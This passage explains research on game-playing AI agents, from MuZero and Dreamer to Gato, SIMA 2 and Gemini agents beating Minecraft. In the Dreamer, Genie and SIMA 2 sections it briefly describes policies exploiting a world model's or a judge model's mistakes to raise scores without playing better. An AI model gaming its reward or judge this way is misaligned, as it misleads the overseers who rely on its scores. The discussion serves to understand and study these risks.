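The three $l$ terms measure the errors in reward, value and policy, where $\pi$ is the search's policy. The last term discourages large weights. As the network improves, its searches improve and give it better targets.

Without being given the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. On the 57 Atari games, its median human-normalised score was 2,041% after training on 20 billion frames of each game. It used separate weights for each game. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, and planning helps little when the model has had no rewards to learn from.

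The value of searching during play depended on the game. In Go, MuZero kept improving as its time per move increased to ten seconds, a hundred times longer than in training, and searching with its learned model worked as well as AlphaZero's search with the true rules. In Atari, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, and MuZero played well even with a single simulation, when it relied on its policy alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training.

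Search during training made a bigger difference. MuZero learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score when it was trained with a model-free objective instead of its own.

MuZero's programmers designed its search to compare possible futures by their predicted reward, so no one has to infer this from its behaviour. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has cited MuZero in arguing that training by reward is riskier than training to predict text.

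### Learning from less play

MuZero's 20 billion frames per game amount to more than ten years of continuous play. EfficientZero, a modified version of MuZero, trained on about two hours of play per game. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested it on 26 Atari games and reported a mean human-normalised score of 194.3% and a median of 109.0%. With the same amount of play, their version of MuZero had a median of 22.7%. The older DQN needed 500 times as much data to reach scores comparable to EfficientZero's. The human players in the comparison had also practised each game for about two hours.

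The most important of EfficientZero's three changes gave the world model more to learn from. MuZero's model learns only from rewards, policies and values, which carry little information about each step. EfficientZero also trains the hidden state that $g$ predicts to match the one that $h$ computes from the next real screen. Without this change, the median fell to 34%.

EfficientZero's second change is to predict the total reward over several steps, because the timing of a reward is hard to predict. In Pong, for example, it is easy to see that a motionless player will miss the ball but hard to tell in which frame the point will be lost. The third change corrects for old recordings, which show the behaviour of a weaker policy, by using fewer of the recorded rewards and running a new search to estimate the rest. Removing the second change reduced the median to 55%, and removing the third reduced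 it to 84%.

EfficientZero beat the human score on 14 of the 26 games, but it scored 97 points on Private Eye, where the human score is 69,571. Like MuZero, it was trained separately on each game. The results show that a world model can greatly reduce the amount of play needed to learn one game, but they don't show that learning one game helps an agent with another.

### Learning inside imagined play

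Dreamer, a family of agents developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, trains its policy inside a world model. The agent first plays the real game and stores what happens. The world model learns from these records to compress each image into a hidden state and to predict the next state and the reward after an action. The policy then plays inside the model, starting from stored situations, and the model predicts the result of each action. The policy and value function learn from the predicted rewards. In the real game, the policy chooses actions directly, without a search.

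*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, which uses the same training configuration for Atari games, robot control and Minecraft. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in 2025.

DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without recordings of human play or a specially designed series of practice tasks. Each episode takes place in a new, randomly generated world, and experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond. Every DreamerV3 agent trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps.

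The researchers blocked different training signals to find out which ones DreamerV3's internal representation depended on. It relied mostly on learning to reconstruct what the agent saw, and less on predicting reward and value. Modern chatbots similarly acquire most of their knowledge by predicting text, and are then trained on reward. An agent that learns from reward may therefore get much of its knowledge from prediction.

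Dreamer 4 goes further by learning entirely from recorded data. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it in three phases:

1. The world model learns to predict Minecraft video. Only a small part of the video needs to come with a record of the player's actions, so most of the model's knowledge can come from unlabelled footage.
2. The network learns to predict the recorded actions and rewards for a given task. The action part is ordinary imitation learning.
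3. The policy plays inside the world model and learns from the rewards that the network predicts. During this phase the world model stays fixed.

The design has to keep the task from influencing the model's predictions. Otherwise, when the task was to find a diamond, the model could predict that one would appear whatever the player did. Hafner and colleagues therefore withhold the task from the part of the network that predicts the future, so the task can affect the imagined game only through the player's actions.

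In the third phase, rewards also differ in size between tasks, a problem PopArt addressed by rescaling returns. Dreamer 4 uses only whether each action did better or worse than expected, not by how much, so a task with large rewards does not dominate training.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without any practice in the game itself. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It also substantially outperformed an earlier OpenAI agent that had learned from recordings, while using a hundredth of the data. Hafner and colleagues see the method as promising for robots, since letting a half-trained robot experiment in the real world can be slow and dangerous.

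This approach blurs the contrast between imitation and reward by combining them. Dreamer 4 starts by copying recorded players, but it can improve on them by practising in its model. If someone swapped the coin and the chest, a pure imitator would need new recordings, while an agent like Dreamer 4 could learn the new route if its model predicted movement accurately and someone updated its reward predictions.

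However, a policy trained on imagined play can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes, as Ye and colleagues mention. If the model wrongly predicts a diamond after some strange sequence of actions, training will reward that sequence. Dreamer 4 partly guards against this by penalising the policy for moving too far from the behaviour it learned by imitation.

### Generated worlds as training grounds

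Dreamer learns a model of the environment it acts in. DeepMind's Genie models instead generate new worlds on request that people or other agents can explore. Google DeepMind (2024) presented Genie 2 as a response to the same shortage of varied training environments that had led to XLand. Genie 2 could generate up to 20 seconds of a world and did not support real-time interaction.

Genie 3 followed in August 2025. It turns a text prompt into a world that a user can move through in real time, at 24 frames a second and 720p, and keeps that world consistent for a few minutes (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, *Genie 3*, 2025). According to *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, NeurIPS's summary of a talk about the model, it could give agents an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments.

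DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. It produces more realistic images and movement, along with sound and spoken dialogue, and users can type instructions to change the weather or add a character while the simulation is running. Accounts of how long a world lasts differ:

- Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page gives a few minutes of continuous interaction.
- The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes.
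- Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026), published when subscribers got access in November, gives about one minute for Genie 4 and up to three for Genie 3.

Two minutes would be long enough for one XLand episode but not for finding a diamond in Minecraft. Objects in Genie 4's worlds can also change their appearance or position, especially in longer simulations. Google DeepMind lists interactions between several independent agents as another unsolved problem. That would limit the use of Genie 4 for games in which other players matter, as they did in XLand.

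Google DeepMind says that agents such as SIMA, its general game player, could learn new skills in Genie 4's worlds, but it lists this as a future application. It has already tested Genie 3 by giving SIMA goals to reach in that model's worlds, and SIMA 2, a later version built on a language model, has also played in them.

Training an agent by reward requires a world for it to act in and a way to score its performance, and XLand's generator supplied both. Genie 3 is not given the agent's goal and only simulates the results of its actions, according to Google's description in TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*. Another system therefore has to decide whether the agent has succeeded. Mynavi News describes a language model that checks Genie 4's output to judge whether each step towards a goal has worked. These judgements could serve as rewards, but an agent trained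 on them would also learn to exploit the language model's mistakes.

### Planning without a built-in search

MuZero's policy played Atari well with almost no search, which raises the question of whether a network can learn to plan without a built-in search. Researchers have studied this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless move can make a puzzle impossible to solve.

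In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DRC using IMPALA's method. DRC has no separate world model and no search procedure. Its memory is arranged in a grid, like the puzzle. The main version runs through its three layers three times before each move.

The researchers defined planning by its effects and looked for three: handling new situations, learning from limited data and doing better with more time to think. After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99% of new puzzles from the easiest set. It had trained on puzzles with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on puzzles with seven. With just 10,000 training puzzles, its success rate on new ones was 6.5 percentage points below its rate on the training set, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for a smaller version of the network.

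To test whether extra thinking time helped, Guez and colleagues made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start. Waiting improved performance on medium-difficulty puzzles by about 5%, but a simpler recurrent network did not improve. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) repeated the training and found that the benefit of waiting appeared within the first 70 million training steps. Later in training, the benefit grew on hard puzzles and shrank on medium ones.

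These results suggest planning, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines the network itself. It counts an agent as planning only if the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

They first used linear probes, which are simple classifiers for reading a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square, one set of probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and which way. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the puzzle, so the network had already computed much of what the agent would do.

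Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes developed at once, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles, the network first formed an obvious route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one. Its plans also became more accurate when the agent had to wait before moving.

The researchers then changed the agent's plans. They built puzzles with a short solution and a long one, and added signals to the network's activity that marked the short route as unused and pointed towards the long one. The agent took the longer walk in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered, compared with 28% to 34% with random signals. When they tried to change the route of a box instead, they succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% with random signals. The agent began to benefit from extra thinking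 time at about the point in training when these plans became readable.

The interventions are strong evidence that the agent acts on its plans, but the evidence that it evaluates them is weaker because it comes mainly from examples of plans changing. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies the parts of a Sokoban network's memory that hold planned paths and the learned filters that extend them.

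Most of this work concerns one type of network in one puzzle, Sokoban. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. The Sokoban results do show that an agent without a built-in search may still plan.

### Whether general agents must contain a world model

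*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment, however it was trained. A model here means an estimate of the probability that a given action in one state leads to another state.

The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its rules do not change.
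- The agent can see the full state, and every state can be reached from every other.
- The agent always takes the same action given the same history and goal.
- For every goal made up of at most $n$ steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Under these assumptions, someone who sees only how the agent acts for different goals can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ whose error is limited by

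$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a lever opens a gate 30% of the time. With its first action, the agent must commit to opening the gate either at most $k$ times in 100 pulls or more than $k$ times. A competent agent will commit to "more than $k$" when $k$ is 10 and to "at most $k$" when $k$ is 50. By varying $k$, an observer can find the point near 30 where the agent switches, and so estimate how often the lever works without pulling it.

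For an event with a probability of 0.5 and a perfect agent, the largest possible error is 0.1 when $n$ is 51 and 0.05 when $n$ is 201. If the agent is half as successful as the best possible agent, the largest error at $n = 201$ rises to about 0.07. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. When the true probability is 0.01, the largest possible error at $n = 201$ is also about 0.01, so a capable agent could know almost nothing about a rare accident.

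Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The procedure still recovered a fairly accurate model, and its average error fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

The theorem does not apply to agents that only need to get the right result on their next step. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be perfect at its task while its behaviour reveals nothing about the environment's probabilities. The theorem does not directly cover the XLand agents either, because they saw only a small camera image. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with incomplete information and to less general agents.

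More basically, the theorem proves that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A table listing the right action for every history and goal would meet the theorem's conditions without predicting anything. Showing that an agent plans requires evidence about how it chooses its actions, such as the interventions in Sokoban. The theorem also applies regardless of training method. An imitator or a language agent that met the same standard would contain a world model too, so the theorem gives no reason to think that training by reward is especially likely to produce one.

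Richens and colleagues suggest that the result could help with safety, since overseers could extract a capable agent's world model and use it to check the agent's plans. The extracted model would become more accurate as the agent got better at long tasks, when oversight also matters more. Extracting a model in a complex environment would require far more efficient methods than the one they tested in an environment with 20 states.

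## Learning many games by copying recorded play

DeepMind's Gato learned by imitating recordings of other systems' play, and its training data also included ordinary text and captioned images. Three years after its release, *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still described Gato as the policy with the most diverse training in sequential decision-making.

### How Gato reads a game

Gato is a Transformer that handles every task as a sequence of tokens, as a language model handles text. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, convert each type of data differently:

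- Text becomes numbers from 0 to 31,999.
- Software cuts images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small image network turns each square into a list of numbers.
- Button presses and other whole numbers keep their values, from 0 to 1,023.
- Continuous quantities, such as joint angles and motor torques, fall into 1,024 equal bins between −1 and 1, which become the numbers 32,000 to 33,023.

Sensor readings can lie far outside the range from −1 to 1, so a formula compresses them first:

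$$F(x) = \operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\log(100\,|x| + 1)}{\log(100 \times 256 + 1)}$$

A reading of 0.5 becomes 0.387, which falls in bin 710 and gives token 32,710. Actions already lie between −1 and 1, so they skip the initial rescaling.

Suppose a simple robot arm has two joints and a camera that produces images of 80 by 64 pixels. The joints are at 0.5 and −2, and the recorded expert responded with torques of 0.3 and −0.6. This single time step takes up 25 tokens:

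| Part of the time step | Raw value | Tokens | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | 80 × 64 pixels | 20 image squares | No |
| Joint angles | 0.5 and −2 | 32,710 and 32,244 | No |
| Separator | None | 1 marker | No |
| Torques | 0.3 and −0.6 | 32,665 and 32,204 | Yes |

A time step in an Atari game has the same structure, with a button number in place of the torques. The loss is the text predictor's loss with one extra factor:

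$$L = -\sum_{l} m_l \log p_\theta(x_l \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{l-1})$$

The factor $m_l$ is 1 for text and recorded actions and 0 for everything else. Gato therefore learns to predict the expert's next action but, unlike Dreamer, does not learn to predict the next image.

The researchers used rewards only to choose which recordings Gato learns from, keeping episodes with a return of at least 80% of the expert's best sustained performance. The sequence itself contains no rewards, and Gato learns to copy both the good and bad moves in those episodes.

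Most of the recordings came from reinforcement learning agents that had each mastered one task or a group of related tasks. The DeepMind Lab recordings, for example, came from an IMPALA agent. The training mix was 85% recordings of control tasks and 15% text and images.

Gato receives no label identifying the task, and some tasks look alike. The researchers therefore began a quarter of the training sequences with a prompt taken from another episode in which the same expert did the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of an episode, so they often showed what success looked like. In tests, Gato's prompt is the start of a successful demonstration. Gato then produces an action one token at a time, the game returns a new observation, and both are added to the sequence. The prompt also guards against Gato's own early actions steering it towards the wrong task, a problem peculiar to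 this kind of agent.

Gato was kept to about 1.2 billion parameters so that it could control a real robot, which needed a new command every 0.05 seconds. At this size, Gato still missed that limit by about 0.01 seconds, even after the researchers cut its memory to a single time step and had it produce all parts of an action at once.

### How well it copied the experts

Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated task and scaled its scores so that 0% matched random play and 100% matched the expert for that task. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of 604 tasks. That count depends heavily on DeepMind Lab, which supplied 254 of the tasks. Gato averaged 91.4% there, 93.2% in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions, and 68.0% in Sokoban, but only 30.9% on the main set of Atari games.

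Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. Reed and colleagues report that a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44 of 51, and that on the other seven the experts it copied had also fallen short of the human score. Learning everything else at once therefore seems to have made Gato much worse at Atari. The researchers took this as a sign that a larger network would do better, and performance did rise steadily across the three sizes they tested, the smallest of which had 79 million parameters.

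To test transfer, the researchers kept four tasks out of training, then fine-tuned a 364-million-parameter version of the model on up to 1,000 demonstrations of each. They compared it with versions that, before fine-tuning, had trained only on related tasks, only on text and images, or not at all.

- In two tasks without images, balancing a pole and assembling parts, training on everything worked best and training on related tasks came second. Training on text and images alone gave no benefit in the first and did harm in the second.
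- In a DeepMind Lab task about collecting apples in the right order, training on other DeepMind Lab tasks was enough to get close to the maximum score.
- In Atari boxing, the network with no earlier training seemed to do best.

Gato did much better when the new task closely resembled an old one. It had learned to stack red blocks on blue ones, and after 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded 60% of the time on a real robot. A new network trained on the same demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts.

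All of these tests involved changing Gato's weights. Showing Gato a demonstration of a new task in its prompt made no significant difference in early tests, partly because its memory held only 1,024 tokens and a single image can use more than a hundred.

### The dispute over the word "agent"

Reed and colleagues call Gato an agent because it observes an environment and acts in it. In his post *Gato's Generalisation*, Oliver Sourbut uses the word more strictly and argues that Gato is neither an agent nor a generalist. In his view, DeepMind compressed a collection of experts into one network that was no more general than the collection. He speculates that Gato recognises each task from the format of its tokens and then uses a mostly separate skill for it. He admits he was playing devil's advocate.

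Another critic, on the forum LessWrong, compared Gato to a folder containing all the expert models and a script that picks which one to run. DeepMind had to train many of those experts to produce Gato's data, so the critic thought Gato's performance on a new task should be compared with that of the closest expert, fine-tuned directly on that task.

Defenders replied that the recordings don't have to come from reusable models. They can come from people, from search programs too slow to run in practice, or from experts with information that the final system won't have, such as the bot that produced Gato's BabyAI data. The defenders' main argument was that scale could help, since early GPT language models were often worse than specialised systems too, but larger ones overtook them. A larger shared network might get better at one task by learning another, which a folder of separate models can't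 do.

In LessWrong's first discussion of *A Generalist Agent*, readers also disagreed about whether Gato can plan. One said that Gato only mimics and cannot simulate the results of different actions. Another asked why a network trained to predict sequences could not learn to do that internally. Gato's Sokoban score could come from planning or from copied habits. Finding out which would take experiments like those of Bush and colleagues, who read a network's plans from its internal activity and changed them.

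The critics were mostly right about Gato, the 2022 network, because its skills transferred to similar tasks but hardly at all to distant ones. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on agents with real or simulated bodies, concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one network across tasks. But the defenders' claim was about larger systems, so it could not be tested with Gato.

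Gato also shows that an agent can act in games without being trained by reward. It presses buttons and moves a robot, yet it learns in much the same way as a text predictor. An argument that training by reward produces dangerous goals therefore does not apply to Gato just because it plays games. Gato is not entirely separate from reward, though, because many of the experts it copied had learned from it. If one of them had found an unintended way to get points, the filter would have kept the episode and Gato would have learned the trick. Reed and colleagues chose imitation only for simplicity and saw no reason in principle why Gato could not also learn from reward.

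### What DeepMind said about safety

Reed and colleagues describe the tools for reducing harm from generalist agents as "relatively underdeveloped" and call for more research before anyone deploys such agents. They list several risks:

- People may treat a robot as human-like and trust it too much when it malfunctions.
- Behaviour may transfer to the wrong setting, such as fighting learned in an arcade game.
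- The technical problem of making very capable AI safe may become harder when one system can operate many different bodies.

Gato's developers at DeepMind suggested extending methods for aligning language models to generalist agents, but they did not test this. DeepMind did not release Gato to users, and its documentation prohibits military use. The risk that Gato would use fighting behavior learned from games in the wrong setting was probably small, because little carried over between distant tasks. That risk would grow if agents transferred more between tasks, as the researchers hoped.

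### Asking for a high score

Gato's training discards poor play, but poor play also contains information. Suppose in recordings of the coin-and-chest game, 70% of players go left from square 2 for a total of 1 point, and 30% go right for a total of 8. A model that only copies these players goes left 70% of the time. If the model is trained with return labels like Decision Transformer's, a user can ask for a total of 8 and the model goes right. Researchers call this return conditioning.

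Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, applied the idea to 41 Atari games with a single network of 200 million parameters. The recordings covered the entire training of DQN agents, so they ranged from beginner to expert play. Before each action, the sequence includes the return over the rest of the recording, and the network learns to predict both.

This removes the need for a person to choose a target for each game. During play, the network first predicts how likely each return $R$ is in the current situation. The program then shifts these probabilities towards higher returns and picks one:

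$$P_{\text{target}}(R) \propto P_\theta(R)\,\exp\left(10 \times \frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

Lee and colleagues measure returns on a scale from −20 to 100. Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 70% to a return of 10, 29.99% to a return of 40, and 0.01% to a return of 100. The shift toward higher returns changes these probabilities to about 15%, 81% and 4%. The program then usually selects 40, which is high but realistic, and the network produces an action that fits that return.

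The network averaged 126% of human performance, compared with 101% for the recordings it learned from. Both averages cover only the middle half of the games, to limit the effect of extreme scores. The network beat plain imitation on 31 of the 41 games, and its three best runs beat the best recorded score in some games. Networks trained on one game each did better overall. Plain imitation improved when Lee and colleagues trained it only on the best 10% of episodes, but return conditioning worked better with all the data, including the bad play.

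The researchers also fine-tuned the network on 1% of the recordings from each of five new games. It outperformed the other methods they tried, and larger versions adapted better. These results are more encouraging than Gato's on boxing, but the new games had the same controls and type of screen as the training games, and the researchers did not test play without fine-tuning.

A network trained this way can't distinguish a good move from a lucky one unless the recordings show the difference. Lee and colleagues suggested that agents acting on reward feedback might be easier to align with human values than pure imitators. Many AI safety writers instead consider imitation safer.

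### Learning from thousands of hours of human play

Gato and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer learned mostly from the play of other AI systems. Videos of people playing games are far more plentiful, but they rarely show which buttons the player pressed. Some players, however, display a picture of their controller on screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. In *NitroGen*, a group led by researchers at the chip company NVIDIA trained a network to read these pictures (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026). It identified button presses with 96% accuracy but was less exact with joysticks.

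NitroGen's developers collected 71,000 hours of video and kept 40,000, from more than 1,000 games. They dropped stretches with little controller input because a network trained on them too often produced no action. They also hid the on-screen picture of the controller so that NitroGen couldn't copy the player's inputs from it. NitroGen takes in one frame and produces the next 16 controller actions.

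Without fine-tuning, NitroGen completed a fair share of 30 tasks in ten commercial games, and it did about as well in randomly generated levels as in fixed ones that it might have seen. To test transfer, Magne and colleagues left a game out of training, fine-tuned NitroGen on it, and compared the result with a network trained from scratch on the same data. NitroGen's average relative gain was 10% in one game and 25% in another. In the second game, the gain was 52% on combat tasks, enough to raise a success rate from 50% to 76%, but only 5% on tasks that depended on the game's own mechanics.

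NitroGen cannot follow instructions or plan far ahead, and its training data contain few strategy games. Giving it more past frames did not improve its performance, perhaps because the action games in the tests rarely require memory.

Game-TARS, from the Chinese company ByteDance, is built on a model that already handled text and images. According to *Game-TARS* (2025), its training data include more than 20,000 hours of play, and the full collection covers over 500 games. ByteDance recorded players' keyboard and mouse input directly and asked many of them to think aloud. Software transcribed their comments, so the model learned to produce written reasoning as well as actions.

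More than 90% of the actions in the recordings repeated the one before, as when a player holds down a key to walk. A model can predict most of these by copying its last action, so it learns little about when to change. ByteDance therefore halved the weight of an action in the loss each time it was repeated. This lowered the model's overall accuracy in predicting recorded actions from 59% to 47%, but raised its accuracy on changes of action from 12% to 39%. Success in Minecraft combat rose from 14.5% to 22.2%. A model can thus be better at predicting the recordings but worse at playing. Reed and colleagues had similarly noticed that Gato's prediction error on new tasks was a poor guide to its scores.

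Game-TARS succeeded in 72% of Minecraft tasks involving movement and objects, compared with 42% for the best earlier agent. Its training data included a lot of Minecraft, so ByteDance also tested it on unfamiliar games. In four browser games, its best attempts were close to or better than those of new players. It also beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, general models from 2025, on most maps of a version of the shooter Doom.

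Adding data from other games raised the model's success in Minecraft from 42% to 65%, and adding images, text and recordings of other computer work raised it to 72%. Training one network on varied data therefore helped at this scale, as Gato's defenders had predicted. But all the games used a keyboard and mouse, and NitroGen's small gains on game-specific tasks suggest that much of what transfers is general skill in movement and combat.

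Game-TARS still makes mistakes that its training does little to correct. When it reasoned before every move in Doom, it sometimes wrongly concluded that it had reached its goal and stopped acting, and its average score fell from 13.2 to 7.2. Both NitroGen and Game-TARS had help from software that paused the game while they computed each move.

ByteDance refined the model's reasoning by keeping thoughts that led it to the same action as the human player, so even this stage trained it to match human play rather than to succeed in the game. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) found that a similar agent trained on demonstrations alone was capable but rarely handled its own mistakes well. Thinking Machines illustrated this weakness of imitation with chess.

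## Game players built on language models

Game-TARS learned only to imitate human players. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 first learned to imitate them, then trained on rewards for completing tasks. More recently, general-purpose language models have played games through code or text without being built for those games.

### From SIMA to SIMA 2

The first SIMA, from 2024, received the screen image and a short instruction such as "Go to the campfire", and produced keyboard and mouse actions. It learned from recorded play with written annotations to follow hundreds of simple instructions in a range of 3D games. The annotations were its only source of language, so it could interpret few words that did not appear in them. It could not write or reason in text, and it often failed in new situations.

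Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2 in November 2025. The agent is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and faster language models (SIMA Team, 2025). It receives recent frames from the game, the instruction and its own earlier text, and outputs text in a fixed format. A simple program converts this text into key presses, mouse movements, private reasoning and replies to the user.

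SIMA 2 can follow instructions unlike any in its game data because Gemini was already trained on language. When a user told it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it reasoned that this meant the red house and went there. It also follows instructions in French or Chinese, although all its game data were in English.

Training begins with imitation, using game data that come mostly from people and were recorded in two main ways. Some players played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one person watching and giving instructions while the other carried them out. The instructions in the paired recordings led to the actions, but players who described their actions afterwards may have given a purpose they never had.

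These recordings don't contain the players' reasoning, so the team chose a small number of good examples and had the larger Gemini Pro write reasoning and dialogue to fit what the player saw and did. Unlike Game-TARS, which learned from players who thought aloud, SIMA 2 learned from explanations that a model invented afterwards. The examples also include moments when the player does nothing, which teach the agent to stand still once it has finished. The team mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data so that the model would keep its other abilities.

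The second stage is reinforcement learning. Each task consists of a saved game state, an instruction and a program that checks for success. To create tasks, the team placed people in random game states and asked what a player could do from there. They also ran the checking programs on recorded play to find moments of success, and they discarded tasks that people could not finish in time. SIMA 2 earned reward for completing a task or correctly answering a question about the game, with extra rewards on some tasks for following instructions well. As in XLand, the reward depends on a goal that changes from task to task, but here the goal is written as an ordinary sentence.

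### SIMA 2 against people

The SIMA Team tested the agent from saved states that were not in its training data. Depending on the game, they judged success from the game's internal data, from text and colours on the screen, or from the votes of five human raters. To make lucky successes less likely to count, they required the on-screen sign of success to last several seconds in some tasks, and in others they allowed the agent only a few more actions after it finished.

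In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to people who had experience with those games. The time limits, some as short as three seconds, narrowed the gap because people did better without them. SIMA 2 came closest to human performance at interacting with the world and managing objects, and was weaker at gathering resources and fighting.

Gemini's general knowledge alone accounts for little of this performance. Without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments and Gemini Pro succeeded at 7.0%, even after considerable work on their prompts.

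The team kept two games out of training for the main test of transfer: ASKA, a recent game about building a Viking village, and a version of Minecraft with set tasks. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 points higher than SIMA 1's in both. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 of the 50 types, while SIMA 1 completed only two types, collecting dirt and fighting a spider. Each type had 15 starting worlds, so this count shows the range of tasks an agent could complete more than how reliably it completed them.

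People who had never played these games tried a selection of the tasks, and on their first attempts they succeeded at about 19% of those in Minecraft and 32% of those in ASKA. The SIMA Team conclude that their agent is approaching the level of a first-time player. But the human players learned the basics within two or three tasks, so they stayed at that level for only a few minutes. People who failed tended to run out of time, whereas the agent tended to explore badly.

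Both games resemble the training games in having tools to craft and resources to collect, and Gemini's training data probably included a lot of text about Minecraft. The team also tested SIMA 2 informally in two less familiar settings. It played the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a story-driven game with an unfamiliar suction tool, while a person gave it instructions throughout. It could also find its way to landmarks in realistic worlds generated by Genie 3.

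SIMA 2 still has trouble with long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checking, and it can have difficulty with precise control and complicated scenes. Its memory is short because processing a longer record would slow its reactions. Adding Gemini Pro as a supervisor helps with planning and memory. Gemini Pro processes the recent video at intervals, writes the next instruction and keeps a summary of events. The two models built a campfire by following a diagram.

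### Learning from tasks set by another model

SIMA 2 can also continue training in a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model looks at the current situation and proposes a task that should be achievable. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its scored attempts. The scoring instructions also penalise unnecessary actions, and the team adjusted them so that the scores would agree with human judgements on a small set of recordings.

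The team first tried the scoring and training on a fixed list of tasks in ASKA. SIMA 2 initially passed fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it passed them all and scored higher on average than people with hours of experience in the game.

However, the same scoring model supplied the training signal and the final scores. If it overrated some kinds of attempt, SIMA 2 could raise its score without playing better. A second ASKA experiment, in which Gemini also chose the tasks, gives stronger evidence of improvement. The retrained agent, following a person's instructions, progressed much further through the game than the original and built a shelter within an hour.

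Genie 3 generated city scenes for SIMA 2 to practise in and natural landscapes to test it in. After practising, SIMA 2 improved on most of the test tasks. This is an early example of an agent learning inside generated worlds, although most of the tasks only involved finding the way to something.

### Four agents finish Minecraft

SIMA 2's main weakness was long tasks. In October 2026, Google DeepMind tried a very long one, beating Minecraft, with agents that did not have to see the screen or press keys. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four copies of a general-purpose coding agent defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, in 27 hours and 14 minutes. The agents wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

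Each agent controlled its character by writing a short JavaScript program, for example to walk somewhere and mine all the iron nearby. The program ran through Mineflayer, a public library for Minecraft bots, and returned either text about the character's position, health and belongings or an error message. The agent then wrote the next program. The four agents could talk through the game's chat and share notes. Their instructions contained one paragraph about the objective and no advice on how to play. Their goal came from that paragraph, and no score from the game guided them along the way.

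Nobody assigned the agents roles. Ten minutes into the run, one called janesick proposed a division of labour, and another, auratian, replied with a different plan. The agents soon settled into collecting food, digging for diamonds, making tools and preparing a portal to the Nether, a dangerous underworld that players must visit to reach the dragon. Within two hours they had diamonds and an open portal. Getting diamonds, an early step in this run, was the end point for DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4.

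To find the dragon's lair, the agents needed an item that flies towards it when thrown. Janesick threw two from different places, recorded their flight paths and calculated where the two lines crossed. That point was 1.3 kilometres from the team's village and 43 metres from the right room. Auratian later drowned while carrying all twelve items needed to open the final portal. Auratian and janesick each told a third agent, bulicame, where the items were and when they would disappear, and bulicame recovered them with two and a half minutes left.

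The agents spent half the run on the dragon, which killed them 69 times. About 21 hours passed before auratian pointed out that crystals on top of ten tall pillars kept healing the dragon. The agents then spent four hours and forty minutes climbing the pillars on stacks of dirt and destroying the crystals. The dragon died 39 minutes after the last crystal was destroyed.

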